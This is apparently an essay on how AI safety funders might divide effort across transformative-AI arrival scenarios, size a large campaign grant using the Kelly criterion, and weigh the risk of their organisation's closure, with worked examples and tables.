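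The authors advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on shorter timelines, because they think this group probably meets the 29–54% condition. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects and new researchers take time, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well at short notice. They tentatively suggest that people who want to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover focus on longer timelines, such as 2045, where the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher.

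Will and Mia have little confidence in their numbers. They call the note rough and several of Mia's inputs "illegible guesses". Before doing the calculation, they expected longer timelines to give better futures, partly because they had underestimated how much a later arrival raises the chance of Chinese dominance. They say that using a slightly different model, or making the estimates on a different day, could have ranked 2027 first. Their agreement on 2035 is not strong evidence either, since Will credits Mia with one of the arguments behind the estimates. The method is more useful than the numbers, especially the reminder to ask what a future without a takeover would be like.

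The advice has also changed since January because less time remains. In January, the 2027 scenario left almost two years to act. At the end of 2026 it leaves one, so a researcher who starts an 18-month project now would finish too late to affect it.

### From leverage to shares

The directors can rank the scenarios by probability times leverage, but the best division of effort also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Let *p* be a scenario's probability, *L* its leverage, *x* the share of effort it receives, and *f*(*x*) the function by which good grows with effort. The directors want to maximise the sum of *pL f*(*x*) over the three scenarios. At the best division, they can't gain by moving a dollar from one scenario to another, so the last dollar does the same expected good in each, and *pL f′*(*x*) is equal for all three.

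With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. Here *f*(*x*) = ln *x*, so *f′*(*x*) = 1/*x* and *pL*/*x* must be equal across the scenarios. Each scenario's share of effort is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage.

If returns diminish more slowly, the good might grow as *x*^η, with η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.3, doubling the effort increases the good by 23%. By the same reasoning, each share is then proportional to (*pL*)^(1/(1−η)). As η approaches 1, the exponent grows and the scenario with the highest *pL* gets nearly all the effort. With linear returns (η = 1), it gets all the effort, because the last unit of effort does as much good as the first.

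Suppose, for illustration, that the directors give early arrival a leverage of 1.5, middle arrival 1 and late arrival 0.6. Multiplying these figures by the planning probabilities gives weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.15, which add up to 1.1. With logarithmic returns, early arrival gets 0.6 ÷ 1.1 = 55% of the effort. The table also shows the result if the directors reverse the leverage figures.

| Returns | Early / middle / late, with leverage 1.5 / 1 / 0.6 | Early / middle / late, with leverage 0.6 / 1 / 1.5 |
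|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 55% / 32% / 14% | 25% / 36% / 39% |
| η = 0.3 | 62% / 29% / 9% | 22% / 37% / 41% |
| η = 0.5 | 71% / 24% / 4% | 18% / 38% / 44% |
| Linear | 100% / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

With logarithmic returns, reversing the leverage cuts the share for early arrival from 55% to 25%, with the forecasts unchanged. Doubling Ada's weight in the pool raises it only from 55% to 62%. The directors have spent weeks on their probabilities and may have spent an afternoon on leverage, though leverage could matter more.

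A leverage of 1.5 for early arrival is also a demanding assumption. If the directors want to prevent a takeover and accept Mia's or Will's view of the future, a leverage of 1.5 requires the same effort to reduce the risk 1.9 times (1.5 × 1.29) or 2.3 times (1.5 × 1.54) as much in the early scenario as in the middle one. The 0.6 for late arrival is easier to defend because it is close to what Mia's and Will's values imply if effort reduces risk equally in 2035 and 2045.

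A small change in the inputs can reverse the allocation in the linear row. With the reversed figures, late arrival gets all the effort because its weight is 0.375, against 0.35 for middle arrival. If the directors raised the leverage of middle arrival from 1 to 1.1, its weight would be 0.385 and all the effort would move there. Returns are close to linear for a small donor whose gift barely changes the size of a field, but an organisation that could double the effort on a problem should expect its later dollars to do less.

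If the directors applied the logarithmic version of the rule to their whole $20 million reserve, they would spend $10.9 million on early arrival. The $15 million campaign would take 75% of the reserve. To justify that share under the rule, the directors would have to believe that η is about 0.56, which means that doubling the effort on early arrival increases the good it does by almost half.

The rule assumes that effort comes in small pieces and that each piece helps in only one scenario. If half a campaign achieves nothing, the directors should compare complete plans with and without the whole campaign. Work that helps in several scenarios should be credited in each. Before returns diminish, a dollar of all-purpose work, which helps whatever the arrival date, has a total weight of 1.1, compared with 0.6 for a dollar that helps only if arrival is early. All-purpose work is therefore better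 if it does more than about 55% (0.6 ÷ 1.1) as much good in each scenario as specialised work would.

### Whether work for late arrival can wait

Even people who give late arrival a large weight might postpone preparing for it, because they will still have time if AI comes late, whereas they can prepare for early arrival only now. So perhaps everyone should concentrate on early arrival and turn to late arrival if the world still looks normal in 2029. An organisation that prepares for 2028 also has time to change its plans if AI comes later, while one that prepares for 2040 does not if AI comes in 2028.

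The argument works for tasks that someone can do quickly when needed. A team that needs six months to write safety tests for the AI of 2035 would be foolish to start in 2027, when nobody knows what that AI will look like. Tasks that take many years are different. Suppose a research field needs eight years to mature and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2035. A founder who starts in January 2027 has a mature field a year before it is needed, while one who waits until January 2029 is a year too late. If AI arrives in 2045, the field loses only two years of work to the delay.

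The Forethought authors accept that early work has some value later, since a community of researchers who prepare for 2027 could move on to other problems. They also warn that putting off all long-timeline work has drawbacks. People may also never start that work. If AI always seems to be two years away, they could postpone it every year, and after a decade nobody would have built a field that takes eight years to build.

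Some of Ord's experience supports starting early. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" that Ord had not heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close. Ord chose to mention these successes, so they show that slow projects can do a great deal of good, but not how often they do.

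His calculation that a new book keeps 80% of its value despite the risk of coming too late is a better guide. The directors can do the same for a project that finishes at the end of 2031, if they assume that AI is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2029 to 2035. Three of those seven years fall before the end of 2031, so the chance that AI arrives before the project finishes is 40% + 3/7 × 35% = 55%.

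| Whose probabilities | Chance that AI arrives first | Value the project keeps | How many times as good it must be as a quick project that is sure to finish in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Carla | 32% | 68% | 1.5 |
| The directors' pool | 55% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Ada | 79% | 21% | 4.7 |

Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. The directors' discount is much larger than his, but a project that would do ten times as much good as the alternative is still the better choice even after applying Ada's. Ord adds that safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later. This favours direct work now, and he says it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

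### The case for concentrating on the next year

*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) argues for concentrating on the near future. Jurkovic wrote it in November, just after METR's report on Anthropic, and puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic argues that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a much slower pace within the next six to 12 months. A project that produces results in 2029 would then be useless.

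Jurkovic thinks that most people in AI safety who don't do technical work are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off in time, and recommends that they switch to one of three strategies:

- persuading AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments;
- lobbying California's legislature or governor for a law or executive order that makes them do so;
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, but only if there is a major incident in the next six months, roughly ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

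For technical workers outside the companies, Jurkovic recommends work that would make a pause possible, such as measuring how far AI has automated AI research and how companies use their computing power. Others could investigate dangerous incidents from inside the companies, whose employees should give them access and time. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence arrives soon.

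The advice resembles Jurkovic's in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024), which was to "speedrun everything" and discount bets on long timelines. But Jurkovic also thought that people outside the AI companies who lacked money, reputation or connections would have little influence on what happened. Such readers have a reason to ignore the new advice, since they may have little leverage if AGI arrives early, however likely that is.

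Leverage over so short a period is hard to estimate. Moses explains that California bills, for example, usually take effect the following January, so a law that has to work within six to 12 months needs an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. The alternatives are a budget bill, an executive order or emergency powers. In 2024, both chambers passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

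Policy can also move faster. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop recommendations on shutdown mechanisms and auditors inside AI companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the state published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors about two months later. They argue that people who have given up on policy gave up too soon.

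The proposals are not yet law, and success in California wouldn't prove that an extra lobbyist had made much difference. Moses expects some version of the shutdown power to pass even if nobody else gets involved. If that's right, a campaigner who joins now and sees the law pass in a year may have contributed almost nothing to it. Moses gives higher priority to making companies accept more independent evaluators.

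Jurkovic's plan could also increase the need for slow work. If campaigners win a long pause in 2027, transformative AI may not arrive until the late 2030s. The world will need ways to verify the pause and better alignment methods before it ends, so someone has to develop them in advance. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility and criticises plans that assume more time, but he is just as critical of plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't.

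### Specialists within a balanced portfolio

Ord agrees that early arrival deserves special attention, but he told Wiblin that the safety community should also pursue slow projects, since a slow project can do enough extra good to outweigh even a large discount for lateness. He would rather individuals specialise while the community covers every plausible period. He thinks people who can achieve something now should keep doing so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior position over a decade shouldn't abandon it.

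People do more good by specialising than by each hedging. Suppose Dana, who used to work at an AI company, can do 3 units of work a year that helps if AI arrives early, or 1 unit that helps if it arrives late. Elias, a young academic, can do 1 unit for early arrival or 2 for late. If each divides the year equally, together they do 2 units for early arrival and 1.5 for late. If Dana works only on early arrival and Elias only on late, they do 3 and 2. They can therefore be right to choose different jobs even if they share the same timeline forecast.

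A specialist needs to know how others divide their effort, because the allocation rule applies to the total effort on a problem. Suppose the field puts 80% of its effort into early arrival, 15% into middle and 5% into late. With the directors' weights and logarithmic returns, an extra dollar is worth 0.6 ÷ 80 = 0.0075 for early arrival and 0.15 ÷ 5 = 0.03 for late arrival, four times as much. In that case a newcomer should work on late arrival, even though early arrival deserves the largest share of the total. If the field instead put 20%, 50% and 30% of its effort into the three cases, an extra dollar would do six times as much good for early arrival as for late.

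In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi thinks that people working to reduce existential risk put too much emphasis on plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Jurkovic complains that too few of them have plans for the next year. Both could be right if most of them are working on plans that would pay off in two to nine years.

The choice of forecast also makes a large difference. Under the planning probabilities, a project that helps only if AI arrives by the end of 2028 keeps 40% of its value, while a project that needs five years keeps 45%. These discounts are similar, so the directors should choose whichever project would do more good if it came in time. Under Ada's probabilities, the early project keeps 70% and the slow one 21%, so the slow one must do more than three times as much good to be the better choice. Under Ord's forecast from March, the early project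 keeps about 10% and the slow one 80%, so the early one must do about eight times as much good.

Jurkovic and Ord would therefore probably still disagree even if they agreed on the timeline. They would also have to agree on whether a campaign can change what AI companies do within a year, and on how often a slow project does ten times as much good as a quick one. METR's report doesn't help answer either question, but the directors could learn something about both by asking how earlier campaigns and research programmes turned out. They should also ask other safety organisations what they plan to work on in 2027. If several are already campaigning for emergency safeguards, the leverage of a further $15 million is lower than 1.5.

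## How large one bet should be: the Kelly criterion and its limits

Suppose the directors ask around and learn that nobody else plans a similar campaign. They then have good reason to fund it, but not yet to give it 75% of their reserve, because even a favourable bet can be too large. Gamblers and investors often size their bets by the *Kelly criterion*, which means staking the share of their capital that makes the capital grow fastest over a long series of bets.

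### Kelly's rule for a repeated bet

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while bookmakers still accept bets on them. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should bet everything and double the money each time. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest average result, but a gambler who does so forever is certain to receive a wrong message eventually and go broke.

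Kelly therefore looked for the fixed share of capital that makes it grow fastest. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *q* = 1 − *p* the chance of losing, and *b* the profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins. (Kelly's own paper uses *p* for the chance of an error.) If the gambler stakes a share *f* of the capital each round, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + *bf* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. After *W* wins and *L* losses, a starting capital of *V*₀ has become

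*V* = *V*₀ × (1 + *bf*)^*W* × (1 − *f*)^*L*.

Over many rounds, the share of wins approaches *p*. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of rounds gives the growth rate per round:

*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *bf*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*).

At the best stake, a slightly larger one neither raises nor lowers growth, so the derivative is zero:

*pb*/(1 + *bf*) = *q*/(1 − *f*).

Multiplying out, and using *p* + *q* = 1, gives *pb* − *q* = *bf*, so that

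*f* = *p* − *q*/*b*.

At even odds, *b* is 1 and the rule becomes *f* = *p* − *q*. A gambler with a 60% chance of winning should stake 60% − 40% = 20% of their capital each round. Growth is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020, or about 2% a round. If the gambler stakes 40%, growth is 0.6 ln 1.4 + 0.4 ln 0.6 = −0.002, so the capital slowly shrinks even though every bet is favourable.

Five rounds show why. With three wins and two losses, the ratio the gambler should expect, a 20% stake turns $100 into 100 × 1.2³ × 0.8² = $110.59, while a 40% stake leaves 100 × 1.4³ × 0.6² = $98.78. Each loss at the higher stake takes 40% of a total that earlier wins have enlarged, and the next win is a gain on a smaller total.

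Over 100 rounds, a gambler who stakes 40% multiplies the starting capital by about 2,200 on average, but a few extremely lucky runs produce almost all of that average. With 60 wins and 40 losses, this gambler has 78% of the starting capital left. A gambler who stakes 20% multiplies the starting capital by about 50 on average, and by 7.5 with 60 wins and 40 losses.

People size bets badly even when they know the odds. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) told people that a coin would come up heads 60% of the time, let them bet on it for half an hour, and paid them whatever they had at the end. About 30% went bust, according to a comment under *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* (2023).

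### What an oversized stake costs

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows *p* exactly. The table shows growth per round at even odds for a gambler who estimates a 60% chance of winning. The column headings give the true chance.

| Stake | True chance 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 20% | −2.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| 40% | −8.3% | −4.4% | −0.2% | 4.1% |

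If the true chance of winning is 55%, the gambler has overestimated it by only five percentage points, but the edge (*p* − *q*) is 10% instead of 20%, so the 20% stake is twice the Kelly share. Staking that much produces about as much growth as not betting and is far more nerve-racking. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, describes increasingly wild swings around the starting capital and adds that most bettors quit during one of the large falls.

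Underestimating the chance by five points reduces growth by about as much as overestimating it by five. If the true chance is 65%, the best stake is 30%, which gives growth of 4.7% a round. A gambler who estimates 60% and stakes 20% gets 4.1%, which is still fast growth, while the gambler who overestimated gets almost none.

Staking slightly less than the Kelly share reduces growth very little, because the growth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Thorp shows that, for small edges, a gambler who stakes a fraction *c* of the Kelly share gets *c*(2 − *c*) of the maximum growth. Half the Kelly stake therefore keeps 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of the growth. In the table, at a true chance of 60%, halving the stake lowers growth from 2.0% to 1.5%.

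In exchange, a serious loss becomes much less likely. In Thorp's model of frequent small bets, there is a 50% chance that a full Kelly bettor's capital will at some point fall to half its starting value. For a half Kelly bettor, the chance is 12.5%. Thorp found that most blackjack players and teams strongly preferred half Kelly or something close to it.

Professional investors often go lower still. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives the example of Mohnish Pabrai's investment in Stewart Enterprises. Pabrai estimated an 80% chance that the investment would at least double within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. On those figures the Kelly stake is 97.5% of the investor's wealth, but Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba thinks a stake much smaller than the Kelly stake was right, because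 Pabrai had other opportunities and might have got the probabilities wrong.

In the 1980s, Ziemba and a colleague also faced a choice similar to the directors'. They had found a seasonal pattern in share prices so favourable that the Kelly stake was almost 75% of their capital, about the same share of the reserve that the campaign would take. They staked about a quarter of the Kelly stake.

### When doubt about the odds calls for a smaller stake

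Being unsure of *p* is not always a reason to stake less on a single bet. Suppose a gambler thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 50% or a 70% chance of heads, and bets on heads once. A 20% stake has a growth rate of −0.020 in the first case and 0.061 in the second. The average is 0.020, the same as for a coin with a known 60% chance of heads. Because *g* is linear in *p*, only the mean of *p* affects the best stake, which is still 20%.

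Baker and McHale's *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013) appears to contradict this. It found that someone who bets on an estimated probability should shrink the Kelly stake, and that shrunken stakes did better than raw ones in simulations and on tennis betting data. SimonM's *Never Go Full Kelly* (2021) turns this work into a rule of thumb, which multiplies the Kelly stake by 1 − 1/(1 + *S*²), where *S* is the estimated edge divided by its standard error.

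Suppose, for example, that the true chance of winning is always 60%, but the gambler estimates it at 55% or 65% equally often. The gambler then stakes 10% or 30%, and growth averages 1.49% a round. The edge is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.1, so *S* = 2 and the rule multiplies every stake by 0.8. With stakes of 8% and 24%, growth rises to 1.61%. Betting less helps even though the estimates are right on average, because the largest stakes exceed the true Kelly share by the most.

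In a comment on SimonM's post, the researcher Abram Demski objected that if *p* already includes all of the gambler's uncertainty, there is nothing left to correct. Both sides have a point, because Baker and McHale use *p* for a raw estimate, while Demski uses it for a considered belief. If the gambler in the example knew that the estimates scatter around 60%, they would believe 60% every time and stake 20%. Someone who has not corrected the probability in this way can roughly compensate by shrinking the stake, but nobody should do both.

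The directors' 40% probability of early arrival is already the average of their three forecasters' probabilities, so the forecasters' disagreement is no reason to shrink a stake. The directors need another reason to bet less, such as evidence that their estimates tend to be too high.

They are probably too high for any bet that someone has proposed. Chu, Wu and Swartz, who study sports betting, observe that bettors often overestimate their chances. When they correct for this, the stakes are smaller than Kelly's in every case they examined. Thorp expects investors to overestimate their chances too, because strategies that worked in old data may have worked by luck, and successful ones attract rivals.

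Selection can produce this bias even if nobody is an optimist. Suppose a committee reviews many even-odds proposals, each with a 55% chance of success. It estimates 50% for half of them and 60% for the other half, so its errors average to zero. It turns down the first group, since the Kelly stake at 50% is zero, and stakes 20% of its capital on each proposal in the second. It has bet only on proposals it overrated, and its capital doesn't grow. People who want to run the campaign proposed it to the directors, who are looking at it closely because it seems unusually good. Both facts suggest that its true chance of success is lower than the directors' estimate.

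When a gambler bets repeatedly on one forecast, many rounds may not smooth out bad luck, because an error in the forecast affects every round in the same direction. If the gambler bets 100 times on the earlier coin, which has either a 50% or a 70% chance of heads, and learns nothing along the way, a 20% stake typically produces a 430-fold gain if the chance is 70% and a loss of 87% if it is 50%. At a 10% stake, the gain is 33-fold and the loss is 40%. The average growth rate is still higher at 20%, but anyone who accepted Kelly's rule because it makes growth almost certain has good reason to stake less here.

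A gambler betting on coin tosses would notice after 50 tosses that heads were coming up only half the time. Someone who makes a series of bets on transformative AI by the end of 2028 gets much weaker feedback and may not find out until 2029 that their estimate was wrong.

When several bets are open at once, the right stake on each depends on whether they win and lose together. A gambler betting at even odds on two separate coin tosses, each with a 60% chance of winning, should stake about 19% of their capital on each. If both bets depend on the same toss, they amount to one bet, and the gambler should stake only 10% on each. A foundation making five grants that all depend on AI arriving early should therefore judge the size of their total as a single bet.

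### Growth and log utility

Kelly's case for the rule is that in a game without end, someone who follows it is certain to get ahead of a rival who stakes any other fixed share, and to stay ahead. This does not depend on how much the gambler values money. In 1961, the statistician Leo Breiman compared strategies by how many bets they need to reach a target and by the size of the fortune after a set number of bets. In the long run, the strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of capital is best by both tests. Thorp used Kelly's rule first to bet on blackjack and later, over thirty years, to size investments that added up to $80 billion.

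The economist Paul Samuelson denied that these theorems show what anyone should do. He held, in *The backward art of investing money*, that only people with *log utility* should maximise expected log wealth. *Utility* measures how much a person values an outcome. Someone with log utility values every doubling of their wealth equally, so going from $1 million to $2 million is worth as much to them as going from $10 million to $20 million.

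In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson made the point with three investors offered a share that is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its price. Dick has log utility and invests half his wealth. Tom minds risk less, with a utility equal to the square root of wealth, and invests everything. Harriet minds it more, with a utility of −1/wealth, and invests two ninths. If Tom and Harriet copy Dick, both are worse off by their own standards, even if they repeat the investment many times.

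Ziemba defends the Kelly criterion in practice but accepts that Samuelson's criticisms are correct in theory. One criticism was that even a very long run of favourable bets does not guarantee a good result. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, repeated 1,000 times. The full Kelly bettor started with $1,000 and typically ended with about $17,000, but made no profit in 130 runs and had only $18 left in the worst. The half Kelly bettor typically ended with about $8,000, made no profit in 46 runs and had $145 left in the worst.

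Demski, in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), examines the common belief that the Kelly criterion is right because bets are repeated. In one example, a player starts with $100 and stakes half their money on each of 100 tosses of a fair coin that pays back three times the stake on heads, so heads doubles their money and tails halves it. Getting 50 heads leaves the player with the original $100, which makes the bet seem pointless, but 51 heads leaves $400 and 49 leaves $25, an average of $212.50. Someone who cares only about the average amount of money will like this bet as much the hundredth time as the first. Demski concludes that people who find this reckless do so because they don't value money that way.

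*The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) defends judging bets by their growth rate on other grounds. It argues that people should care about growth over time because they live through their bets one after another and cannot average over outcomes that didn't happen. The paper accepts that this is mathematically equivalent to log utility. Demski finds the reasoning ad hoc because someone has to choose which quantity to average over time, and that choice introduces the logarithm.

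Samuelson seems to me to have won the argument about principle. The theorems of Kelly and Breiman show what happens to capital, but the bettor must still decide whether that is the goal. Harry Markowitz, a founder of modern portfolio theory whom Ziemba quotes, tied that decision to what the bettor values. Kelly's rule is best in the long run for someone who values the rate of growth itself, but someone who values final wealth in a fixed way may do better with another rule, however long the game lasts.

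Even so, the growth argument supports a limit that most people can accept, which is to stake no more than the Kelly share. Staking more increases risk and reduces growth, so only someone who puts great weight on rare, enormous wins would do it.

### Altruists and double-or-nothing bets

Some altruists do put weight on such wins, and their argument is reasonable. A rich person benefits much less from a second million dollars than from the first. But if a charity can save one life for every $5,000, the second million saves as many lives as the first, and those lives matter just as much. An altruist whose returns do not diminish should therefore be *risk-neutral*, meaning indifferent between a certain $1 million and a 50% chance of $2 million.

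For a bet that doubles the stake with a probability of 51% and otherwise loses it, the Kelly stake is 51% − 49% = 2% of the bettor's money. A risk-neutral donor stakes everything, because the expected result is 1.02 times the stake, and does so again each time the bet is offered. After ten rounds, the donor has about a one in 840 chance (0.51¹⁰) of having 1,024 times the original sum, and otherwise has nothing. The expected result is then 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times the original sum. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX later collapsed, said he would take bets of this kind with the whole world at stake.

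The donor's reasoning is valid if returns really don't diminish. It fails quickly if they diminish even slightly. Suppose the good a donor does grows as money to the power η, as in the rule for dividing effort between scenarios. At even odds, the best stake then satisfies

((1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*))^(1−η) = *p*/*q*.

| How the good grows with money | Best stake at a 51% chance | Best stake at a 60% chance |
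|---|---|---|
| As −1/money (Harriet) | 1% | 10% |
| Logarithmically (Dick) | 2% | 20% |
| η = 0.5 (Tom) | 4% | 38% |
| η = 0.9 | 20% | 97% |
| In proportion to money | 100% | 100% |

At η = 0.9, doubling the money increases the good by 87%, so returns barely diminish, but the best stake on the 51% bet is still only 20%. Staking nearly everything on so small an edge requires an η of about 0.99. With a 60% chance, the altruist's case for a large stake is much stronger. Harriet's row also shows another reason to use half Kelly, since she should use it even if she knows the odds exactly.

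The Kelly fraction applies to all the money devoted to a problem, and few donors own much of it. Suppose a field has $500 million and its returns are logarithmic. The Kelly stake on the 51% bet is 2% of the field's money, or $10 million. A donor with $10,000 for that field can stake all of it and remain far below the limit. So a small donor should be close to risk-neutral even in a field where returns diminish steeply. But if a thousand such donors all bet on the same toss, they reach the limit together, possibly without knowing about one another.

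*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar correction for individuals by counting the future earnings of people with careers ahead of them as part of their wealth. In its example, an even-odds bet with a 75% chance of winning, the Kelly stake is half of one's wealth. If future earnings add 20% to that wealth, the stake rises to 60% of what the person has now, and if they are worth more than current wealth, the person should bet everything they have now.

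The directors could count future donations in the same way. If they were sure of receiving another $20 million, their capital would be $40 million and the campaign would use 37.5% of it. But donors might give less if the campaign failed, so only donations that would arrive even then belong in the sum. A large funder has even less to add, because it may supply much of its field's money itself. Returns on AI safety spending also probably diminish much faster than at η = 0.9.

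### From bets to AI strategy

If we use the directors' own numbers in the formula, the campaign's chance of paying off, *p*, is at most 40%, their probability of early arrival. Because *f* = *p* − *q*/*b* cannot exceed *p* at any odds, the upper limit on the stake is 40% of the reserve, or $8 million, which is less than the campaign's $15 million cost.

The directors would have to estimate the odds, *b*, themselves, because nobody quotes odds for emergency safeguards. If they judge that success would be worth ten times its cost to them, the formula gives a stake of 0.4 − 0.6/10 = 34%. If they judge it worth three times the cost, the stake is 20%, and at one and a half times it is zero. They would be choosing the stake by choosing *b*, even though the calculation would make the choice look scientific.

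The campaign's payoff also doesn't fit the Kelly criterion, which assumes that a winning gambler gets the stake back with a profit and can bet both again. The campaign doesn't get its $15 million back even if it succeeds, because the money buys influence over how companies develop AI. It would be a favourable bet in Kelly's sense only if success attracted more than $37.5 million in new donations, since *b* must exceed *q*/*p* = 1.5. This condition measures only fundraising, so a campaign could fail it and still prevent a catastrophe.

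Kelly noted that his rule requires the gambler to be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount of each bet. He gave the example of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and does not let him reinvest his winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value. A one-off grant from money set aside for the purpose is like that dollar. If the directors had $15 million that they could spend on nothing else, Kelly's rule would give them no reason to hold any of it back.

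Transformative AI will also arrive only once, and it may arrive before the long run does. With a 60% chance of winning each bet and the Kelly stake, capital takes about 34 bets to double. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a paper in *Management Science*, warns that the long run can be very long for risky bets such as business ventures. An organisation that makes three large commitments a year would make six before the end of 2028. After six bets, the gambler with the 60% coin has a 46% chance of having less money than at the start.

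For these reasons, the directors should not use *f* = *p* − *q*/*b* to set a budget. But the reasoning behind the formula still applies, because they will also make other grants, run other campaigns and publish predictions, all of which draw on the same money and reputation. If they put half of what they have into each of five projects in turn and all five fail, 3% of the reserve remains. If they put in a tenth each time, 59% remains. Their losses multiply as a gambler's do, even though their gains do not come back as money. They should therefore set each commitment as a share of what they have left, not of what they had when they wrote their strategy.

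Influence can also compound a little. Officials who have worked with a campaign once may take its next call, and a group whose warning proved right will find it easier to raise money and recruit. A public prediction stakes some of this influence, and a group whose reports, fundraising and testimony to legislators all depend on a 2028 prediction being right has staked most of it at once. The group would stake less by giving a probability for 2028 instead.

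*Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* uses two bettors, Alice and Bob, to show when it is safe to consider only average returns. Each has $100 and a 60% chance of doubling what they stake. Alice can buy a hundred separate $1 tickets, each with its own draw. She can spend all her money every round, and she will usually end the first with about $120. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price, and will soon be broke if he spends everything each time. If he bets the Kelly stake instead, his money grows about 2% a round, a tenth of Alice's rate.

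A funder with a hundred small grants is in Alice's position if the grants succeed or fail for unrelated reasons, such as whether a researcher has a good idea. If they all depend on transformative AI arriving by the end of 2028, the funder is in Bob's position. By the directors' probabilities, there is then a 60% chance that every grant is worthless. Spreading the money across preparations for different arrival periods reduces this risk far more than spreading it across grantees who are all preparing for the same period.

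The directors can also ask the campaigners what they could do with $7.5 million. Staking half the Kelly amount keeps three quarters of a gambler's growth rate, but a campaign's benefit depends on its budget in a different way. If the benefit is proportional to spending raised to the power η, half the budget keeps 81% of the benefit at η = 0.3 and 71% at η = 0.5. Neither figure holds if a campaign with half the budget would achieve nothing. The campaigners are better placed than the directors to know which of these is true, though they have an obvious interest in the answer.

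## When an organisation's survival should limit its bet

Paying for the whole campaign could force the organisation to close once its last $5 million ran out. Its directors could easily give this risk too much weight because they work there.

### Ruin and catastrophe

If humanity lost control of AI, every project would end at once and nobody could start again. A charity's closure is less final, because other charities carry on and its staff can join them. The case for extreme caution about losing control of AI therefore doesn't apply to a charity's closure. Directors who turn down a campaign that might prevent a catastrophe, only because it might bankrupt their charity, are wrongly treating the two losses as the same.

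Reserves also have no value in a future that the organisation was meant to prevent. If transformative AI arrives in 2028 and goes badly, $20 million in the bank will be useless. Survival matters only because of the work the organisation could do later, so the directors should ask how much that work is worth and how likely it is that it will be needed.

### A test for bets that risk ruin

The directors can compare what the campaign adds if AI comes early with the later work they would lose by closing. The campaign is worth its risk if

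*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *V*.

Here *p* is the probability of early arrival, and *G* is the extra good the campaign does in that case. The variable *d* is the fall in the organisation's chance of still operating in 2029, and *V* is what it would achieve by continuing if AI comes later.

In the running example (all figures illustrative), the organisation's ordinary work achieves 4 units of good if AI comes early, and the campaign would raise this to 10. The organisation has a 95% chance of still operating in 2029 without the campaign and a 40% chance with it. Continued operation is worth 10 units if AI comes later. With a 40% chance that AI comes early, the campaign's expected gain is 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4 units, and its expected loss is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.40) × 10 = 3.3 units. The directors should therefore reject the campaign.

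The break-even probability is 5.5 ÷ 11.5 = 48%, found by solving 6*p* = 5.5(1 − *p*). But this assumes that nobody else would do the work the organisation left undone. If others would do half of it, the loss halves and the break-even probability falls to 2.75 ÷ 8.75 = 31%.

| Whose probabilities | Early arrival | Expected gain | Loss if nobody replaces the work | Loss if others replace half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
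| Ada | 70% | 4.20 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| Pool, Ada's weight doubled | 47.5% | 2.85 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| Pool, equal weights | 40% | 2.40 | 3.30 | 1.65 |
| Bruno | 35% | 2.10 | 3.58 | 1.79 |
| Carla | 15% | 0.90 | 4.68 | 2.34 |

Doubling Ada's weight brings the campaign almost exactly to break-even. How much of the lost work others would take over makes a bigger difference. If they would take over half, even Bruno should approve the campaign. At the directors' own 40%, the campaign passes if others would take over more than about 27% of the lost work.

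Replacement is easy to overestimate, though. If another group hires the organisation's researchers and drops a project of its own to pay them, that project is lost instead. The directors should count as replacement only work that adds to what other groups would have done anyway.

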